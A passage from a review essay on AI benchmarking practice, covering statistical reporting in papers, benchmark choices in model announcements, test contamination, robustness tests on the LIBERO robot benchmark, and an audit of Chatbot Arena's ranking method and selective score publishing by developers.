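| Error bars or similar | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The conventional held-out test was more common in vision than in language, appearing in 99% of CVPR papers and 80% of ACL papers. About 29% of the papers at both ACL and CVPR tested on data from a different source, compared with 16% at MICCAI. A quarter of the ACL papers and none of the CVPR papers reported statistical significance, though many papers in the sample called their results "significantly better" in the everyday sense.

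The comparison is imperfect because the team divided the papers by expertise, so different people probably judged the language and vision papers. The ACL papers also go back to 2017, while the CVPR papers go back only to 2019. These differences could explain a small gap, but are unlikely to explain one of 24 to none.

Hutchinson and colleagues think the usual tests suit researchers who want to know whether a learning method is good. Someone deciding whether to use a program needs to know how it will behave in a particular setting, and an accuracy score leaves much of that out. For example, the score penalises a vision system equally for missing a pedestrian on the pavement and missing one who is crossing the road. The papers also rarely analysed errors or gave examples of what a model did, and this weakness was much the same in language and vision.

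In robotics, *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on vision-language-action models (VLAs), a kind of robot policy. Most ran 10 to 20 trials for each combination of policy and task. None reported confidence intervals or a paired test, which compares two policies under matched conditions. Arkhangelskiy names one recent exception, a study of "large behavior models" with 50 to 200 trials per combination, in which testers didn't know which policy they were running.

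Thirteen papers is a very small sample, and Arkhangelskiy, who works for Positronic Robotics and is proposing a leaderboard with different statistics, has some incentive to find fault with current practice. But the result is believable because it agrees with other roboticists' complaints about sample size. Robotics also doesn't seem unusual in leaving out the statistics, since no CVPR paper in Hutchinson's sample reported significance. The omission does more harm in robotics because a score from 20 trials is much less precise than one from thousands of photographs.

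Neither count directly measures how much weight readers give to a leaderboard. A roboticist who reports a success rate from 15 trials may be making a table like the ones in vision papers, or may only want to show that the robot can do the job, and a reader can't tell which from the number of trials.

### Which scores companies announce

Most people hear about a new language model from its developer's announcement. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines which tests these announcements mention. It covers 139 releases from 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and one nonprofit, the Allen Institute for AI. Of these releases, 112 named at least one benchmark.

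The announcements named 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from that year's mathematics contest, which appeared in 46.8% of the releases. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. A reader comparing two models from their announcements may therefore find few benchmarks in common.

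This is compatible with Koch's finding that researchers concentrate on a few datasets, because developers can all report the same handful of tests and then each add several that nobody else uses. The figure of 63.2% also counts an obscure benchmark the same as AIME, and the sample includes models that generate images, audio and video. Developers have no reason to run most of the same tests on a video model and a chatbot. The figure therefore probably makes comparing two chatbots look harder than it is.

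To find the most popular benchmarks, Baack and colleagues couldn't simply count releases, because a developer with many models would have had too much influence. They used

$$\sqrt{N_{\text{developers}} \times N_{\text{releases}}}$$

A benchmark that appeared in 20 releases from one company would score about 4.5, while one that appeared in 10 releases from five companies would score about 7.1. AIME 2025 ranked first, followed by GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

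Developers disagree about what these tests measure. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Some listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI once moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who compares two companies' "reasoning" scores may be comparing different skills.

Some developers also report their models' results on benchmarks they wholly or partly created. There were 36 such benchmarks, and OpenAI alone had created ten. A company may have an honest reason to write its own test, such as needing to measure an ability that no existing benchmark covers. But doing so removes the separation between examiner and competitor that made results in DARPA's speech contests hard to fake.

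Criticism of a benchmark seems to have little effect on its use. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of specialist questions, about 40% of them in mathematics. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the 2025 announcements that included a score on the test came after the report. Developers may not have known about the errors, or may have thought that leaving out a score that rivals published would look worse than reporting one from a flawed test. The second explanation fits the economic argument that competition keeps flawed benchmarks in use, but a count of announcements can't confirm it.

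Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in these announcements work more as marketing than as measurement. The selection of tests fits this view, though nobody interviewed the people who chose them. Their claim that companies increasingly write the benchmarks has weaker support. People affiliated with industry made up 43.9% of authors across all the benchmarks and 49.3% across those published in 2025. But the data covers only announcements from 2025, so it compares new benchmarks with older ones that were still in use. If academic benchmarks take longer to catch on, the newest group would contain fewer of them even without any trend.

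Baack and colleagues also found no benchmark for bias or safety in the announcements. They left out model cards, the technical documents in which developers usually report such tests, so the finding covers only what companies advertise, not everything they test.

### What language researchers believe

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed natural language processing researchers about controversies in their field in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). One statement read, "Currently, the field focuses too much on optimizing performance on benchmarks." Respondents said whether they agreed, then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would, choosing from five bands such as 40–60%.

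Respondents greatly overestimated how much other language researchers believed benchmarks were useful. If this is right, benchmarks could persist partly because researchers misjudge each other's views. An author who privately doubts a score's value may still include it in a paper because they expect reviewers to want it, and each reviewer may then take the score as a sign that everyone else cares about it. Michael and colleagues give a similar example of a junior researcher who avoids an important topic for fear that reviewers won't value it.

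The sample makes this less certain. The results cover only the 327 of the 480 people who completed the survey who had written at least two recent papers for the field's main venues, about 5% of the researchers who qualified. Americans were overrepresented, at 58% of respondents against 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society. The team also recruited through Twitter and personal contacts.

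This affects the guesses too, because respondents were estimating the views of the whole field, but the team could check the estimates only against the people who answered. If critics of benchmarks were more likely to answer a survey about controversies, respondents may have judged the field correctly, and the overestimate would come from the sample. The finding is therefore some evidence, but not strong evidence, that researchers misjudge the field's views.

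On another question, respondents split almost evenly over whether language models could understand language in some non-trivial sense. This fits Campolo's idea that scores let researchers work together without settling deeper disagreements. But it doesn't show that benchmarks reduced conflict, since the same people might have worked together just as well without them.

### Interviews about leaderboards

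The most direct comparison between fields is *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), an interview study of six graduate students and two postdoctoral researchers. They were recruited mainly through the computer science department at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Three worked on language, two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area.

All three language researchers said reviewers expect a comparison with the state of the art, and nobody else reported such pressure. One called it "a tradition that you have to compare your methods with highest SOTA". A researcher in human–computer interaction said papers in that field can be accepted even if their models are no longer the newest. The systems and privacy researchers said work in their fields is judged by theoretical guarantees, such as proofs that a method protects private data.

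Of the eight people, only the three language researchers reported the pressure. If the pressure were unrelated to field, the chance of this would be 1 in 56. That is suggestive, but the calculation treats the eight people as independent, and people from the same department may share supervisors or opinions. Sadeghi and colleagues say that the sample is too small to generalise from.

The study's choice of fields is a bigger problem for the comparison with vision. It didn't include vision or robotics as separate fields, and the participants outside language mostly used language models as tools, so they had less reason to compete on how well the models performed. Vision researchers might well have reported the same pressure, given what Torralba and Efros wrote in 2011 about getting a paper into CVPR.

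Sadeghi and colleagues' main finding is what they call a trust paradox, in which all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. This is a little hard to reconcile with their finding that five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the interview. The interviewer had shown participants examples, so some may have been describing how they would use a leaderboard. It seems safer to say that people who already knew leaderboards used them to narrow down their options. Seven of the eight relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations when choosing a model.

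For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. The interviewees included academics, industry researchers, product staff and policy analysts, and all had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. The academics generally thought public benchmarks were a suitable way to track research progress. People in product and policy work often found benchmarks inadequate for important decisions, even when their own organisation had designed the tests.

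Participants used benchmarks more often to rule models out than to choose them. A low score could stop a company from deploying a model, but a high score didn't guarantee deployment. This is a sensible way to use an imperfect test, because a model that fails easy programming questions is unlikely to program well, while one that passes them may still be unable to work with a company's code.

These answers fit the difference between comparing methods and showing that a product works. They also suggest that someone's job affects their view of benchmarks as much as their field does. But Hardy and colleagues recruited interviewees through professional contacts, social media and participants' recommendations, and their sample was heavily skewed by gender. Nineteen interviews can show why people use or ignore benchmarks, but not how common each reason is.

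The academics' answers do not necessarily conflict with the criticism in the 2022 survey, because a researcher can think a benchmark tracks progress reasonably well and still think the field spends too much time trying to raise the score.

### SOTA-chasing and the case for a common score

Researchers use the term "SOTA-chasing" for work that reports a record score but teaches readers little. One complaint is that a leaderboard shows who won but not why. TREC, a yearly series of search workshops, tries to discourage SOTA-chasing by having participants sign a form that forbids explicit advertising of their results. An overview of one TREC contest grouped the entries by method, which is more useful to someone building a search engine than the name of the winner. Systems built on neural language models did best, followed by other neural networks and then traditional methods.

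Critics also worry that linguists and dictionary-makers, who used to be a larger presence at computational linguistics conferences, are leaving the field. Some reviewers now suggest that hand-built language resources, such as databases of word meanings, no longer matter because neural models work so well. These resources can still help explain what a model gets wrong, even if they don't raise its score.

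A good score also may not carry over to a new task. In 2006 IBM began trying to win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with a system designed for TREC's question-answering test. The system wasn't good enough for the show's questions, and IBM needed another five years of work to beat two of the best human players.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine learning conference, adds that large laboratories have an advantage whenever reviewers expect record scores, because they can afford the biggest models and the most experiments. Reviewers may also take size and complexity as signs of depth. A small group with a good idea may therefore have to attach it to an expensive system before anyone will consider it.

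The paper proposes instead starting with an idea about how a system works, deriving a pattern it predicts, and designing an experiment to look for that pattern. One example is mixup, a training method that blends pairs of training examples and their labels. If mixup works as its designers think, fading from one picture to another should change the program's prediction roughly in a straight line. A researcher can check this on a fairly small network without beating an existing score.

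This would be a better way to learn why a method works, but a benchmark is still the obvious tool for an engineer choosing among ten methods. Diaz-Rodriguez accepts that benchmarks are useful and mainly objects to making them the standard for every paper. In Diaz-Rodriguez's view, reviewers should not reject a paper mainly because it lacks a state-of-the-art result. The position paper doesn't measure how often they do so.

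The best argument for benchmarks is that a common score helps people who lack connections or a famous employer. Koch told AIhub that perhaps five graduate students might be able to judge a given paper and its code in detail, while a benchmark makes the contribution clear to many more people. A well-funded institution can also pay to collect and label the data once, so that others don't have to. AlexNet's ImageNet result, which anyone could understand, shows how much a common score can matter.

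Judging research by a benchmark score also saves time. Koch thinks benchmarks helped machine learning grow quickly because researchers could rely less on slow peer review and on agreement about theory. AI Watch (2021), a European Commission service, similarly described benchmarking as gradually replacing traditional methods of judging research, and said its use had boomed since 2016. But a good score can replace a careful reading of the paper only if the benchmark measures something worth improving.

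There is also evidence that outsiders don't often set record scores. *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) traced the links between the researchers and institutions behind about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks. Long-term collaborations between universities and companies dominated the record scores. The tests also come from a small group. In the Koch and colleagues study, datasets from 12 institutions accounted for more than half of all use. Princeton came first in a looser version of the count, presumably because Li was there when ImageNet appeared.

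These figures don't show that benchmarks created the inequality. Rich institutions do well under peer review too, and long-running collaborations may win because they have more experience. Neither study compares outsiders' success with what it would have been without a common score, so neither can show whether such a score helps them.

Outsiders could probably compete more easily in 2012 than they can now. AlexNet's creators needed graphics chips and a good idea, while a competitive language model requires far more computing power than most universities can afford. One researcher told Sadeghi and colleagues in an interview that reviewers sometimes asked why a paper hadn't used a larger model, even though that was practically impossible on an academic computing budget.

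## Experiments that replace or alter the test

To find out whether a benchmark score would hold up on a different test, researchers run the same systems on a new or altered test and check whether the scores fall and whether the systems' ranking changes. Publication counts and interviews can't provide this evidence.

Scores may fall on a new test because developers fitted their systems to the old one, or just because the new one is harder. The ranking of the systems helps to separate these causes, because a harder test should lower every score, while fitting should lower some systems' scores much more than others.

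### A second ImageNet test

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar. They followed the original organisers' procedure as closely as they could, collecting new photographs from Flickr and asking Mechanical Turk workers which ones showed the right object. The share of workers who accepted a photograph, called its selection frequency, is a rough measure of how clear the picture is. The researchers then chose ten photographs for each of the 1,000 categories so that the new set's selection frequencies roughly matched those of the original.

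Existing classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But their ranking barely changed, and each point of improvement on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The most recent classifiers lost slightly less than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had been fitting them to the old photographs. This agrees with the evidence from Kaggle contests that heavy reuse does little harm to a test's rankings.

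Recht's team concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder in some way that the matching had missed. They also built a set from the photographs with the highest selection frequencies, and the classifiers scored about two points higher on it than on the original. Which photographs they kept could therefore move the average score by about 14 points.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), by Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, explains most of the fall. Only a few workers judged each photograph, so its selection frequency depended partly on chance. If the new Flickr photographs were on average less clear than ImageNet's, a new photograph that 70% of workers accepted was more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same score to be an unclear one accepted by chance. The new set would then be harder even though the measured frequencies matched. After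 correcting for this, Engstrom's team could not account for about 3.6 of the 11.7 points, so overfitting can explain little of the fall.

ImageNot, the dataset made to differ from ImageNet, is a tougher check on the ranking. A group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems took its pictures from an uncurated web crawl, choosing them only by how well their captions matched a category. The order of the networks carried over, and so did each network's improvement over its predecessors. However, because the group retrained every network on ImageNot, the result supports ImageNet only as a way to compare designs. It doesn't show that a program trained on ImageNet will work well on other photographs. In 2011, Torralba and Efros tested classifiers on datasets other than the ones they were trained on, and the scores fell by about half.

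### New arithmetic problems and shuffled answers

Language researchers have a stronger reason to doubt their scores, because the test questions may be in the training data. GSM8K's grade school math problems have been online since 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write a new set of problems, GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers matched its difficulty to GSM8K's, using measures such as the number of steps in each solution.

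Several model families did worse on the new problems, by up to eight percentage points in the final version of the paper, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on the old and new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions tended to lose more, which suggests that memorisation explains part of the drop. The losses varied between models, unlike those on ImageNet, and fitting to the test would produce that variation.

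Other experiments kept the questions and changed their form. In *When Benchmarks Are Targets* (2024), Alzahrani and colleagues altered details of MMLU, such as the order of the four options or how the testing program identifies the model's choice. Some models moved as many as eight places in the ranking. Shuffling the options doesn't change what a model needs to know, so these moves can't reflect differences in knowledge. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned GSM8K questions into templates and filled in different names and numbers. Every model's score fell when only the numbers changed, though the strongest models' scores fell very little. Adding an irrelevant remark to the question lowered scores much more.

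All these results describe models from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the size of the problem now. More recent work has mostly tested models on new questions. *MathArena* (2025), by Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, gives models mathematics contest problems soon after they appear. It found strong signs that contamination had inflated scores on the 2024 AIME contest, but the best models also did well on harder contests too recent to be in their training data, so contamination was not the whole source of their ability. Benchmark builders have since gone further by using unsolved problems, as in the test Epoch AI describes, because no model can have memorised the answers.

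### Contamination and practice

A contaminated model has seen the test questions themselves, which is a different problem from practising for a type of test. New questions are a good way to expose contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave a mathematics model from the Qwen2.5 family the first 60% of each question in a popular test, and it completed the rest correctly for more than half of them. On a newer test it completed none correctly.

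Developers can train a model on thousands of questions similar to those in a test without showing it any of the test questions. The model will do just as well on new questions of the same type, so an experiment like GSM1k can't detect this practice. The extra skill is real, but the score may be a poor guide to how the model handles other kinds of tasks.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt tested Hardt's remedy of giving every model the same practice. On MMLU and GSM8K, newer models had been outscoring older ones built with similar computing power. After all the models had trained on the same practice material, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

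### Moving the objects in LIBERO

LIBERO, a robotics benchmark, by design tests policies on the same tasks they were trained on. It has 130 tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Most papers report results on four suites of ten tasks each (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), and a policy attempts each task 50 times. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that only the objects' starting positions differ between training and testing, and by too little for a person to notice.

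They changed one feature at a time and tested three policies that, by their account, all scored above 90% on the original test. When they moved the objects, OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, while the newer π0.5 scored 38% on the Goal suite and 8% to 20% on the other three. Some failures looked like replays of a demonstration. When told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing, a policy grasped the can of soup that the experimenters had put in its place, and when they left the spot empty, it grasped at the air. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was the nonsense string "fdsgfdsgsd".

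The policies did well when only an object's appearance or the wording changed. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a policy that replays its training movements passes both tests. These successes also make the overall average misleading. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) note in *RageVLA* that OpenVLA averages 52% across all the changes, even though it fails every attempt with moved objects or a new task.

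Reports of LIBERO-PRO often exaggerate when they say that policies collapse after slight changes. The position test on its leaderboard makes a large change, swapping the places of objects. LIBERO-PRO also has a graded test that moves the target object in steps of 7 cm. When Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 on this test, the policy succeeded in about 91% of attempts with the object moved 7 cm, 60% at 14 cm, and 11% or fewer at 28 cm.

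The altered tests also have faults. Singh and Kanjilal found that the usual software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. A policy may therefore receive the old instruction but be scored on the new goal, so a policy that followed its instruction would fail. They cite a rerun, reported in an online discussion, in which π0.5's score on new tasks rose from 4% to 26% once it received the right instruction, but they did not repeat the run. The fault doesn't affect the position test, where their own run of π0.5 on the Object suite gave 19.5%, close to the leaderboard's 17%.

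### Which policies held up

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of six policies under four of the changes. The last column is a simple average over all seven, including lighting, image noise and object layout.

| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Instruction reworded | New background | Average of seven |
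|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 | 72.9 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 46.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 | 55.9 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 50.5 | 39.3 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 67.7 | 63.0 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 25.3 | 16.1 |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 95% to below 30%, holds for π0 and UniVLA when the camera moves, but OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 60% of the time. Much of the difference seems to come from a second camera on the robot's wrist, whose view changes little when someone moves the main camera. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera scored 16.8% on the same test. Fei and colleagues also credit varied training data for the robustness of π0 and π0-FAST. That explanation is less convincing, because π0 did very badly in the first two tests.

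The order of the policies changed, but less than these falls suggest. UniVLA beat π0-FAST by ten points on the original test and trailed it by 62 when the camera moved. But of the ten policies, the top three and bottom two on the original test kept those places when scores were averaged over the seven changes. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order.

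The reworded instructions did little harm because OpenVLA-OFT made little use of the instructions. Its success on the Object suite hardly changed when Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction. When they named a different target, success fell almost to zero, and the policy usually went for the original object.

A test that is too easy can also hide differences between policies. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept every LIBERO task the same and changed only the robot's setup, for example by twisting the camera mount or wearing down the gripper pads. The average success rate of eight policies fell from 93% to 77% at the middle severity and 51% at the highest. X-VLA dropped from first place to sixth, while π0.5 rose from fourth to first. Their original scores, 97.6% and 96.9%, were so close that the difference could have been luck, so LIBERO had not established which was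 better.

### What later models score

Newer models still do worse on LIBERO-Plus than on the original LIBERO, but the drop is much smaller than it was in 2025. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) cites LIBERO-Plus averages of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a model that also predicts future camera images, compared with 98.2% on the original. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model's success rate fell from 96.75% to 80.03% when it was run on all 10,030 variants without extra training.

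These figures count any completed task as a success. In one π0.5 run with a moved camera, Higham and colleagues saw the robot drop a bowl, pick it up again and finish the task. That run scored the same as one without mistakes.

Models improved more recently on LIBERO-PRO's moved objects and new tasks. Singh and Kanjilal's model averages 55% on those two changes, while π0.5, which is more than ten times as large, averages 11% on the leaderboard. They trained their model on about 130,000 demonstrations in which a program had rearranged the objects and scenes. This gave the model practice with the type of change that LIBERO-PRO tests, although they did not use the benchmark's files.

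The practice seems to have taught the model something useful. A separate part of the model locates the objects and passes on a list of their positions. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in that list and left the camera images alone, success on the original Object tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. Shuffling would not have affected a policy that was replaying a memorised movement. Singh and Kanjilal also describe a rival approach in which a large language model writes and debugs a program for each task. With the strongest language model, this approach comes close to full success on the altered tests, though its two most successful versions took about an hour and cost $12 to $18 per task.

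Training on one kind of change doesn't necessarily help with another. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version also trained on the changes in LIBERO-Plus. The extra training helped when they moved or twisted the main camera. On faults that didn't involve that camera, such as an arm that turned slightly away from the commanded direction, the two versions scored within two points of each other.

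### A robot policy that looks up its movements

A high score on LIBERO may not require a trained policy at all. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, built a program that copies from the demonstrations. It works as follows:

1. The program stores about 137,000 moments from the demonstrations, each with the movement that followed it.
2. During the test, it compares the current camera images, instruction and arm position with the stored moments.
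3. It picks the 13 most similar moments, with no more than one from each demonstration.
4. It blends the movements that followed them, giving the closest matches the most weight.

If $d_i$ is the distance to stored moment $i$ and $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the movement that followed it, the basic version of the blend is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbf{a}_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-d_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\tau}}$$

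where a smaller $\tau$ gives more weight to the closest matches. The program recognises similar images with a network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet.

It succeeded in 91.7% of attempts on LIBERO, a higher rate than three of the nine trained policies in the comparison. On a sample of 420 LIBERO-Plus variants it scored 82.4%, ahead of seven of the nine and three points behind π0.5, which came first. Its success rate fell less between the two tests than any trained policy's did. π0-FAST's rate, for example, fell from 90.6% to 25.7%.

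The result doesn't prove that the trained policies are also copying, since two systems can reach the same score in different ways. But Grachev and colleagues also found that the policies' movements stayed close to demonstrated ones. If a lookup program can reach 90% on LIBERO, that score alone isn't evidence of generalisation. The same is true of many of the LIBERO-Plus tests, because most of the changes leave the required movement much the same. Grachev and colleagues did not try LIBERO-PRO's rearranged objects, where copying should work less well, and they acknowledge that LIBERO's many similar demonstrations favour their method.

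One of their checks helps explain the blank-instruction result. When the lookup program ignored the instruction, its score on the Goal suite fell from 97.6% to 8.8%, but its score on the Object suite stayed above 99%. The pictures in the Object suite are apparently enough to identify the task. A policy that ignores the instruction there is exploiting a weakness in the test, and training may have done little to make it learn anything else.

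### Are LIBERO records real improvements?

Researchers still publish many LIBERO scores, with 79 papers reporting them in March 2026 alone. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues audited the claims to a new record and found that only 19.8% were provably statistically significant. The rest may include real improvements, but the published numbers don't establish them.

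When two policies each succeed in about 97% of 2,000 attempts, their success rates must differ by about one percentage point before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and neither can improve by more than about three points. Smaller samples require larger differences. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a change that appeared to raise a policy's average from 87.9% to 90.9%, but the p-value was 0.561. If the change had no effect, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance more than half the time.

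A record score can be reproducible even if its lead over earlier scores is not statistically significant. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reran OpenVLA-OFT on the four suites and came within 1.1 points of the published score on each. But reproducing a score depends on using the same version of the model. Fei and colleagues list 94.2% for π0, while Grachev and colleagues got 71.9% from a public version.

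Language model rankings can be just as fragile. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions, and only two of the 12 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were significant. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), however, six of eight such gaps were significant with only about 160 tasks.

### Scores and rankings across the fields

Jiang and colleagues ran the closest robot counterpart to the second ImageNet test. They used CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, which gives a policy a chain of up to five instructions and counts how many it completes. They drew new starting positions for the blocks from within the range covered in training. X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 tasks to 3.14, GR-1's from 3.24 to 2.50 and RoboFlamingo's from 2.37 to 1.87. As with ImageNet, every score fell and the ranking stayed the same. But on CALVIN the best policy lost the most, and its lead over the second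 shrank by almost a third. Gradual fitting to a public test would produce this pattern, though three policies are too few to establish that it happened.

Whether systems keep their ranking seems to depend more on how the test changes than on the field. New examples of the same kind left the order nearly intact in vision and on the robotics benchmark CALVIN. Changing the form of the test altered the order in both language and robotics, especially among systems that had nearly equal scores. Scores fell most in robotics, but the fields can't be compared fairly because experimenters chose changes they expected to cause trouble, and some required the robot to make a new movement.

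These experiments suggest that misleading scores aren't unique to language research. Robotics researchers adopted a benchmark that tests policies on the same tasks they were trained on, and kept reporting scores on it after a program with no trained policy could have scored above 90%. Language research lacks a common training set, a problem that LIBERO and ImageNet largely avoid. When a language model does worse on new questions, outsiders usually can't check whether the old ones were in its training data.

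## Audits of public leaderboards

Developers can train on published questions, so one remedy is to let people ask new ones. Chatbot Arena, which researchers from UC Berkeley and other universities launched in 2023, works this way. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, had gathered more than three million votes by spring 2025. It now also ranks image and video generators, and RoboArena applies the same idea to robots.

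An arena has no answer key to check votes against, but auditors can still examine how the site turns votes into ranks and how it treats the companies whose models it ranks.

### From votes to ranks

The simplest ranking would use each model's share of wins, but that would favour a model that happened to face weak opponents. Since December 2023 the arena has used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each competitor an ability score, $\beta$, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

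$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_B - \beta_A}}$$

A program finds the scores under which the recorded votes would be most probable. The site then converts them to a more readable scale:

$$\text{Arena score} = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta$$

Suppose model A has an Arena score of 1,300 and model B has 1,200. The 100-point gap is a difference of 0.576 in $\beta$, so A should win $1/(1+e^{-0.576})$, or 64%, of the votes between them. With a 10-point lead, A should win only 51.4%, so the top model on the leaderboard may lose almost half its votes against the runner-up.

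In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the arena, Singh, Nan and colleagues calculate that a score based on $n$ votes has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. After 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points and the margin of error is about 12 points. The arena accounts for these margins when it assigns ranks, since two models with overlapping margins may be equally good.

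### The 2025 audit

Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. The arena's published data left out tests of unreleased models. The team looked for those tests by running 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asking each model who had made it. The team disclosed that eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

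The team found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores, and publish only the score they liked. It counted 27 such versions from Meta in the weeks before Meta released Llama 4, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. The team found none from university laboratories.

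A model can give the wrong name for its maker. Several models gave OpenAI or Google, but the team concluded from their code names that they belonged to LMArena. Other companies also build on Meta's open models, and the resulting models may give Meta as their maker. But LMArena's point-by-point reply did not dispute the count of 27.

The audit also found that the arena gave some companies far more data than others. Models from OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On its busiest day, one Google model appeared in 52 of the 152 comparisons that the team sampled (34%), while the highest daily figure for any model from the Allen Institute for AI was about 3%. These maximums exaggerate the usual rates, partly because choosing the highest day favors lucky counts, but luck is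 very unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

More arena data could help a company train for the arena. To estimate the effect, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with arena conversations making up none, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from arena users, where another language model compared each version's answers with those of a small Meta model. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. The paper's headline gain of "up to 112%" is relative, and equals 26 percentage points. MMLU scores barely changed, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

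The training improved the model at one type of task, much as practice for an exam would. The experiment doesn't show how far the model would have risen in the real arena, because no people voted in it. ArenaHard's rankings usually agree closely with the arena's, but may not for a model trained on arena data. The audit also doesn't show that any company trained on its share of the data, though Goodhart's law suggests that some would. Companies could have benefited from seeing earlier questions, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

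### Publishing the best of several scores

As with robot policies, reporting only the best of several versions can raise a score even if the versions are identical. Suppose a model's true Arena score is 1,200, but luck makes each measured score 10 points too high or too low, with equal probability. The higher of two copies' scores will be 1,210 three times out of four, and will average 1,205. With five copies, the highest score will average more than 1,209.

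Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two margins of error overlapped, so the scores were not meaningfully different. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher score still benefits from the chance difference.

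The two sides disagreed most about the size of the benefit. The audit gives inconsistent figures for the simulated gain, about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that this gain depended entirely on how much the audit team assumed the versions would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 identical copies with 3,000 votes each. A standard error of 6.3 points implies a gain of about 14, so LMArena is right that luck alone adds little.

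Real versions differ in quality as well as luck. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring of 50 versions would on average score about 47 points above the typical one, and about 43 of those points would reflect real quality. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias. LMArena replies that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. LMArena has the better statistical argument, since voters really would prefer the chosen version. But the ranking can still be unfair when every score is accurate, because a developer that enters only one version can't choose among several.

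This defence depends on the company releasing the version it tested. Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry was an experimental version that differed substantially from the model the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

### The reply and the new rules

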